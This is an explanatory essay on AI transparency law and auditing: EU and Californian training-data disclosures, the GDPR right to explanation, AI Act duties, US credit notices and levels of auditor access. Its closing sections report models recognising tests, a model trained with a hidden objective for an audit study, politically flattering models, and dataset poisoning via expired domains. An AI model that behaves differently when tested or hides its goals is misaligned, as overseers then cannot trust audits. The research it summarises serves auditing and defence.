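- For publicly available datasets, the developer names the large ones and describes the rest.
- For data that its crawlers collected from the web, it describes the crawlers, the period and the content, and lists the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- For licensed data, it discloses little more than that it has licences, because the rightsholders already know.
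- For other private datasets, it gives names only if the public already knows of them.
- For data from its own users and data generated by AI models, it gives general descriptions and the names of generating models that are on the market.

Developers report sizes in three very broad ranges and can keep the exact mixture secret. The form has no field for labelling instructions or for who rated the model's answers during training, so it would not have exposed a mistake like the one in the health case. The form mainly helps people who own content and want to know whether a developer took it.

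Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. They found four by smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and used 242 questions to grade all five for clarity, completeness and usability. The Phi-4 document scored 33% for transparency. Microsoft had answered the question of whether it used public data to train the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

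The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

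Since then, most of the large developers have published something. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the grading by Blankvoort and colleagues, listed 80 summaries at the start of December 2026, along with 46 models that appeared to need one and had none. Of the 64 summaries it had graded, those from small developers that work with open data scored highest. No model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta got higher than a C+ for either transparency or usefulness.

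### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the template closely. It states that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, that some of the data date from as late as August 2026, and that OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. It also names three earlier OpenAI models that generated training data. ChatGPT users can act on the disclosure about conversations by changing a setting.

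The section on sources is much less detailed. Under large public datasets, OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The question about whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders offers the answers yes and no, but OpenAI ticks a third box, "Other". An illustrator cannot find out from this document whether OpenAI collected pictures from a particular website.

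OpenAI could defend the missing names by pointing to the wording of the Commission's notice. A footnote calls for a list of domain names, but the main text refers to a summary of that list "in a summarised narrative form", and a category is a kind of summary. This still seems a poor reading, because the notice gives "example.com" as the format and the stated aim is to let rightsholders enforce their rights. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that an earlier OpenAI model with the same grades lost points mainly for giving general answers where the template encourages detail.

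In the summary's section on crawling, OpenAI dates the data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The data presumably includes pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI lists only its own crawler.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for its Apertus 1.5 models, uses the same form very differently. The institute names 18 large datasets, most with a licence and a link, gives the total as 17 trillion tokens, and links to a complete list and to much of the code that prepared the data. It removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from crawls made as early as 2013.

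The Apertus summary has faults too. The institute answers "yes" to the questions about crawlers and AI-generated data but gives none of the details. It also says it excluded data under "share-alike" licences, yet the licence it lists for one speech dataset is partly share-alike, and it doesn't say whether it left that part out. This may only be a mistake in the form, but a reader can notice it and ask about it because the institute named the dataset, whereas OpenAI's categories don't allow a comparable check.

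A high grade doesn't always mean readers learn much. The image company Bria trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness. The template requires little information about such data, so Bria could fill it in well without identifying many sources.

### California's AB 2013

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, how and why it cleaned them, and when it collected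 them.

In some respects AB 2013 comes closer to what an inspector needs than the EU's template does. It requires developers to disclose how the data serve the system's purpose and, for labelled datasets, what types of labels they contain. But it is vaguer about how much detail developers must give, and it doesn't require them to name websites. OpenAI's Californian disclosure groups the data behind all its systems into broad sources such as public material and partnerships. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

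xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop the law just before it took effect. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend enforcement while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge objected that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision ten days later, so the duty remains in force.

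Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 would help our applicant, because they cover generative or general-purpose models and the lender uses a formula with four parameters.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared the large developers every year since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition, gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators its main model satisfies, such as whether the company discloses the sources of its data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

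The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But these changes can't explain the whole fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that, among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the first two places to the last two. Data have been a weak point in every edition. In 2025, companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what the data contain.

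The indicators differ in how much a company must disclose about its data to earn a point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for an indicator that requires the five largest sources of public datasets, because OpenAI disclosed none. It gives OpenAI 1 for an indicator about crawling, which requires the crawler's name and how websites can opt out. That information is useful to website owners, but OpenAI could earn the point without disclosing any site it had crawled. Astra's summary, from nine months later, names one public dataset and would probably still not satisfy the first indicator.

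The index measures what companies disclose, which the researchers can't verify. A developer that openly describes sloppy data governance scores higher than a careful one that keeps its records private.

### Why developers withhold information

xAI's case rests mainly on trade secrets. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replied that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to give away.

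xAI's argument for secrecy has some merit for the data mixture. Developers learn through expensive experiments how much code, mathematics and conversation to use and how to filter them, and the EU's template lets them keep this knowledge secret. The argument is much weaker for the names of public datasets and popular websites, which every competitor already knows. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can sell models and still disclose nearly everything the index covers, although IBM may have less to lose than the developers of the leading models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI claims secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people.

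Copyright gives developers another motive to withhold their sources, though companies rarely cite it. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind Grok of training on pirated books. A developer's lawyer will understandably advise against publishing anything that helps the plaintiffs in such a case, including a list of sources. For the public, this is a reason for disclosure, because copyright is hard to enforce when nobody can find out which works were used. Open Future (2024) makes the same argument about privacy: the concerns that prevent developers from sharing the data itself are reasons to be open about what it contains.

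Disclosure can be compatible with privacy because a description of the data need not include the records. A lender can disclose that it holds credit files, where they come from and how it matches them, without revealing an applicant's debts to anyone else. This protects privacy less well when the dataset is small, because a description such as "one borrower from this village defaulted" may identify the borrower.

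Security is the most interesting reason for withholding details, because exact disclosure sometimes helps an attacker. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains from such a list and put new pictures there. They calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets in 2022 for $60. This is a reason for caution with complete lists of addresses, but it doesn't justify withholding the names of large websites, whose domains are not for sale. Carlini and colleagues also proposed a defence that requires more disclosure, in which the dataset's creator publishes a digital fingerprint of every picture so that anyone who downloads a replacement will notice.

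The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of California's law, argues that large companies control access to information about how they build their systems, and that the public needs that information to make informed choices. This is true of information the public can use, but it doesn't settle how long a list of required disclosures should be.

### Checking whether a disclosure is true

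The disclosures described so far depend on the developer's honesty. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking work by work whether a model was trained on particular content. If a summary omits a web domain, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that the developer tell rightsholders on request whether it used content from that domain. A website owner can also search the server's logs for visits by GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but a visit doesn't prove that the pages were used to train a model.

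An auditor with access to the developer's records can trace training data back to its source, which exposes entries without a proper origin. To find datasets the developer left out, the auditor can start from other records, such as download logs, storage bills or payments to data suppliers, and check that each dataset they reveal appears in the disclosure. An audit that starts from the developer's own list can confirm every item on it and still miss the datasets left off. Even a thorough audit depends on the logs being complete.

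Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so auditors have to take samples. If a share $p$ of the records is faulty, a random sample of $n$ records contains no faulty one with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose matching by name has put a stranger's data into 1% of the lender's files. A sample of 300 files then has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to test the matching rule, but a poor way to find one particular mistake. If our applicant's file is the only faulty one among 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. The lender must not choose the sample, and the auditor must also recognise the fault, which means comparing the file with the credit bureau's original or asking the applicant.

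Cryptography can show that a record has stayed the same. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. To commit to a record $x$, the lender picks a long random number $r$ and publishes

$$c=H(r\,\Vert\,x)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means that $r$ and $x$ stand one after the other. The random number matters because D can only be 0 or 1, and without it anyone could hash both values and compare. If a dispute arises later, the lender reveals $r$ and $x$, and an auditor recalculates the code. If the lender has quietly changed the file since the refusal, the codes won't match.

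For a large dataset, a developer can hash each record, combine the resulting codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one code remains, then publish only that code. The developer can then use about 20 codes to show that a particular record belongs to a dataset of a million, without revealing the other records. This partly addresses the objection about trade secrets, because a developer can commit to its data now and reveal the data only to a court or regulator.

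A commitment doesn't make the data true. If the lender committed to the stranger's default on the day it arrived, every later check would confirm that the file still contains it. A commitment also doesn't show that the model was trained on the committed dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test that. The developer hands over the data, their order and saved versions of the model, and the verifier repeats selected stretches of training to check whether they lead from one version to the next. If the verifier relied only on repeating 50 stretches out of 1,000, a developer who added undisclosed texts to a single stretch would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. Leading developers would also have to give the verifier access to their data and a good deal of computing power.

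Outsiders can sometimes identify an undisclosed training source when a model repeats a text word for word. Apertus's developers prevented their models from repeating long passages by leaving about one token in 50 out of the loss calculation during training. This protects copyright holders from copying, and it barely reduces transparency for Apertus because the data are open. If a developer with secret data did the same, copyright holders would lose one of the few signs they can look for without anyone's permission.

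## Which explanations and disclosures does the law require?

A person who has been refused a loan gets little help from what developers publish about their training data. In the EU, that person has rights under two main laws. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions about people, whether they come from a neural network or a formula with four parameters. The AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It also creates duties to inform the companies that use AI systems and the authorities that supervise them.

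### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that seriously affects them and is "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

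Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed a year later. They pointed out that lawmakers had put the right in the preamble and left it out of Article 22. Article 15 also refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests something an organisation can describe before it makes a decision. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that people could demand a general description of how a system works, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it.

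Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would be worth much even if it existed. People harmed by an algorithm rarely have the time or expertise to act on an explanation, so Edwards and Veale preferred measures that don't depend on anyone filing a complaint, such as impact assessments and certification.

### Ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled part of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

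CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It sued, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. The judgment became final, but the company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had complied, so CK had to go to court again.

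The Vienna Administrative Court then noticed something worse than vagueness. According to the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, her credit standing was very good. The assessment that actually counted had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company would have to disclose:

| The expert's list | The same item in the loan example |
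|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex | Income and the default on file |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | 40 + 30I − 20D − 10ID |
| The value that CK received for each factor | I = 1 and D = 1 |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | The income above which I counts as 1 |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's | The scores of other applicants |

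The expert added the other scores so that CK could check the rest. With the loan formula, an applicant who saw the data and score of one person of each of the four kinds could recalculate all four parameters. But the applicant would then know the lender's formula and other people's finances. Because of the same concern, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to see.

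### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced (paragraph 57). Its main reason, that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it, resembles the one Selbst and Powles had given. The ruling contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's central claim that the GDPR contains no such right.

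The explanation must contain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). The judges arrived at this phrase by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The judges treated the versions as complementary and combined them.

The explanation must enable the person to understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the calculations doesn't excuse the company from providing it (paragraph 61). It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement (paragraph 59). For a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result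 (paragraph 62). This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, after Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the right existed.

In paragraph 59, the Court found only that a complex formula is insufficient by itself. It did not rule that companies never have to disclose a formula. Nor did it assess each item on the expert's list, and it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to CK. For a formula as short as the lender's, printing it next to the table of four scores may well be the clearest explanation.

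The Court also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile that the phone operator received, she could demand it as her own personal data (paragraph 64). The company must also explain why that profile contradicted the result it had reported to her (paragraph 65).

The Court held that a country can't exclude access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law had done (paragraph 75). A company that considers information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, can't simply refuse access. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see (paragraphs 74 and 76).

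### What the ruling gives our applicant

The applicant with sufficient income and a default on file now has a good claim to an input-output explanation. The lender could say that the decision depended on income and defaults, and that the score would have been 70 instead of 40 without the default. The ruling also requires the lender to explain the mechanism, but only in outline, and the lender probably doesn't have to mention the −10.

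It does not give the applicant information about training. The Vienna court had asked whether a company must disclose the origin of its parameters, and the Court's answer does not specifically require this. The applicant also learns nothing about how the lender chose the ten past loans behind the −10.

The stranger's default falls under a different part of the same article. The Court pointed out that people check whether their data are correct through the general right of access, not the right to information about the logic (paragraph 63). The GDPR also entitles them to have errors corrected and to receive any available information about the source of data that came from someone else. An applicant who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for a copy of the file as well as an explanation.

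All this applies only if the decision is automated. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes how the Court widened that category in December 2023. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether another company concludes a contract. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely because a bank clerk takes the final step. But if a loan officer really examines the whole file and then follows the score, the decision may well fall outside Article 22, even if the score strongly influenced it.

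### Can a complex model meet "actually applied"?

The word "actually" requires an explanation to be faithful, and "equal weighting" shows how easily one can fail that requirement. The imitation of the loan formula from earlier sections, 42.5 + 25I − 25D, gives income and defaults equal weight, as do the Shapley values of +25 and −25, which are correct for one choice of reference. A lender could therefore run a standard explanation method and report "equal weighting" in good faith, yet misdescribe the formula, in which a default subtracts either 20 or 30 points rather than 25.

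Read strictly, paragraph 58 would require the lender to know the steps by which its model turns an application into a score. Nobody can yet give such an account for large neural networks in general. Since complexity is no excuse, on this reading a lender could not lawfully let such a model decide on its own. People who want interpretable models for high-stakes decisions would welcome that result, but the reading fits badly with paragraph 62, where the Court called it sufficient to explain how a change in the data would affect the result. Anyone who can query the model can find that out, so the Court probably would not have called it sufficient if it wanted companies to explain the model's internal computation.

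On the more lenient reading, a company must tell the person which data it used and make some true statements about how the data affected the result. This seems closer to what the Court meant, and a company that uses a complex model can satisfy it. But "actually applied" must still exclude something, most obviously any statement that nobody has checked against the model that made the decision. The lender would therefore have to keep the application and the model version, rerun the case with D = 0, and report the resulting score. A surrogate could suggest which changes to try but couldn't replace the rerun. If a language model made the decision, the lender would need several runs, and the model's own written reasons would not be enough.

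A counterfactual explanation can mislead even when it is true. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described its hidden assumptions in 2020, before the ruling, but their criticism applies directly to paragraph 62. Such an explanation assumes that the person can do something to bring about the change in the data, that doing it will change nothing else that matters, and that the model will be the same when the person applies again. The researchers also warned that a company can usually choose among many true explanations. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features could tell an applicant to borrow less and not mention that a different postcode would also have led to approval. The Court did not specify which variations a company has to report.

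Applicants also cannot easily check what they are told. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself. The Court did not grant her the list of other people's scores, and its procedure for secrets leaves the checking of protected material to authorities and judges. That is sensible, since authorities and judges can compare the explanation with the formula without publishing either, but it requires a court or authority with the necessary expertise and a very patient claimant. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the ruling, which then sent the case back to Vienna. The case illustrates Edwards and Veale's argument well.

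### Whom the AI Act informs

The AI Act divides information among several recipients. For a credit-scoring system, the main duties are these, with "provider" meaning the company that develops the system and "deployer" the lender that uses it:

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The affected person | The role of the AI system in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
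| Article 13 | The deployer | Instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks, and on interpreting its output |
| Article 14 | The staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | Technical documentation on design, training, data and tests |
| Article 12 | Mainly the provider and deployer, and authorities on request | Automatic logs of events while the system runs |

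The Act doesn't cover rules defined solely by people. If an analyst picked the lender's four parameters by hand, the formula is not an AI system, so none of these provisions applies, but the GDPR still does.

Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the European Parliament inserted Article 86 only in 2023, at least indirectly in response to wording that Wendehorst had proposed, and that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained anything like it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as displayed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

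The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act over the GDPR is that it can apply even when a human took the decision. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that this should include any use that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result, because otherwise the article would add almost nothing after the SCHUFA judgment. They also argue that a deployer of a high-risk system can't escape the duty by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task. Both arguments are reasonable, though recital 171 is narrower than the first, since it refers to decisions based mainly on the output.

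For our applicant, the most useful part might be the system's "role". The lender would have to disclose whether the score alone decided the application or a loan officer considered it along with other evidence. No feature attribution would reveal this fact about the procedure. Article 86 seems to require less disclosure about the model itself than the GDPR ruling does, because "main elements of the decision" need not include the principles that the model applied. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

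The lender can only pass on the information it has. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the instructions need only describe features that help explain an output "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply with a system that explains very little, leaving the lender to work out explanations by submitting altered applications and comparing the outputs.

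Article 14 covers overseers, who can still prevent a bad decision. They must be able to disregard the output, and the Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. To catch the stranger's default, though, an officer would have to look at the credit file and perhaps phone the applicant.

Authorities get the fullest account. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it is designed to optimise, how it was trained, how it performed in tests, and the data governance required by Article 10. If documents and tests prove insufficient, authorities can examine the source code. The Act therefore requires a good deal of transparency about mechanism and training, but the applicant has no right to see the documentation. Small companies may use a simplified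 form. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

The logs are of limited use for individual complaints. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to record the input data that led to a match. It does not require this for credit scoring, so a log might show that the system scored an applicant without showing that D was 1. Providers and deployers generally have to keep logs for at least six months. An applicant who discovers the stranger's default after a year may have to rely on the records that financial law requires the lender to keep.

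### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 11 to 14. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of regulated products, these sections will apply from 2 August 2028.

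Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the omnibus did not postpone. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and this is still formally correct. A refused applicant might therefore think the right has existed for four months.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has almost no effect in practice. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies credit scoring as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 86 arguably applies anyway, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already in force. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle. If a high-risk system is in use before Chapter III begins to apply, the whole Act, including Article 86, applies to its "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that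 date on.

Taken literally, this means that no private lender has to give an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. After that, a lender that keeps using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 could avoid the duty indefinitely. According to recital 39 of the omnibus, the exception also covers later copies of the same type and model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if their systems don't change. A court might read Article 111(2) more narrowly, since the recital deals mostly with product requirements and little with individual rights, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on that.

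Article 26(11), which requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, is also postponed. Someone who doesn't know that a lender used AI has little reason to ask what role it played.

For now, the GDPR matters more, and it has not changed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the proposal to amend the GDPR is separate from the AI omnibus. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, the Commission's plan would significantly change the rules on automated decisions and loosen transparency duties. Member states seem to have been reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

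The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that they had yet to negotiate with the Parliament (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those negotiations produce a law, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court of Justice interpreted them.

### Refusing credit in the United States

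Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A reason such as "default on file" would be specific enough, but "you did not reach the required score" would not.

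Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can find the reasons for a scoring system's decision by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or of all applicants. This is a form of feature attribution that predates SHAP by decades. For our applicant, both comparisons identify the default as a reason. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

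In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a position on complex models similar to Europe's. A lender can't justify vague reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The bureau added that lenders who use post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. This guidance is more explicit about faithfulness than anything in the European judgment. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute itself, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

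An American notice contains less about the decision than the Court of Justice requires. The lender needn't say what would have changed the result, and the applicant has no general right to have a person review the refusal. The notice does help applicants check the data, however. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell applicants that they can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors.

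EU consumer credit law contains a similar rule, separate from the GDPR and the AI Act. A lender that refuses an application because of a database search must tell the applicant the result and identify the database. A newer directive adds a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, even if the processing doesn't decide the case alone. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under these rules, the lender would have to tell our applicant which database contained the default, and the applicant could then find out that the debt was a stranger's.

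## Which kind of openness serves which goal?

The table shows what five parties have to be able to do at the lender, and what they need for it.

| Party | What they must be able to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Spot a wrong entry, contest the refusal, or work out what to change | Their own file and its sources, a tested counterfactual, and someone who can correct the decision |
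| Professional user, such as a loan officer | Recognise when to overrule the score | The application itself, the system's known limits and error rates, and news of how earlier cases turned out |
| Developer | Find the cause of a fault and repair it | Internal access, the training data and the records of the training run |
| Auditor | Show whether the system meets a given standard | Query access to the version in use, past decisions and, for some questions, internal access or training records |
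| Regulator or public | Set standards, compare systems and make companies change them | For the regulator, the power to demand any of the above; for the public, audit results and plain descriptions of the system and its data |

Zednik also lists the "data-subject", a role that the table leaves out. In this case, the data-subjects are the ten past borrowers behind the −10. They may object to the lender's use of their records, and no explanation of why the lender refused our applicant would help them do so.

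Professional users mostly need to know where a system stops being reliable. One of Naik and colleagues' interviewees said that products come with a list of what they can do but very rarely a list of what they can't. For a loan officer, the most useful item on a list of limitations might be that the system doesn't check whether a credit file belongs to the applicant.

### How much access does an auditor need?

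Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query the model. White-box access lets them examine weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access allows some of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. White-box and outside-the-box access can't replace each other, because an auditor can't assess the training data from the weights alone or query the model with only the documents.

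Their main reason is that queries can prove that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that none does. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. With access to the model's gradients, a program can search for inputs that make the model fail. Further training on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

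Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with query access can only collect answers and look for flattery. An auditor with internal access can also train a classifier to recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter in this way than finding no flattery in its answers. That holds only if the classifier was good enough to detect the information had it been there, and they admit that such methods are imperfect.

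They also warn that developers who know the test can adjust a model's outputs on the test cases. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel engines, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without inspecting the software, which suggests that an unannounced test can make up for a lack of internal access. Unannounced tests are harder to run on current language models, because some can recognise a test without being programmed to. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 had to read the model's activations to discover this.

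Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of query-based audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil argues that an audit has to establish whether a system is treating some group badly. In O'Neil's view, the people who repair the system should find out why, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. O'Neil uses all the available records of how the system treated real people, so the audit doesn't depend on guessing the right inputs.

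This describes an audit for discrimination well, but it relies on records of past decisions, which are not query access. They are closer to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, and O'Neil mentions regulators who have to insist on getting them. Records and queries also reveal different things. For example, past decisions could not reveal whether the lender was using the postcode formula, but one invented application could.

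Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position in between. They want auditors to have at least query access, because it is inexpensive, protects trade secrets, works on any kind of model and produces evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. To decide what else an auditor needs, they propose treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test.

Suppose the lender uses a language model, and an auditor suspects that a certain postcode makes the model more likely to refuse an applicant. The auditor submits 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. The two decisions differ in 30 pairs, and in 24 of these the model refuses the applicant with the suspect postcode. If the postcode made no difference, a split of 30 at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. This test puts the burden of proof on the auditor. A law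 could instead require the lender to show, with 95% confidence, that the postcode changes fewer than 1% of decisions, which would take about 300 pairs with no differences.

Neither test involves looking inside the model. But Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. An auditor who accuses the lender of choosing a rule in order to exclude people needs emails and design documents.

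In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access directly by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped.

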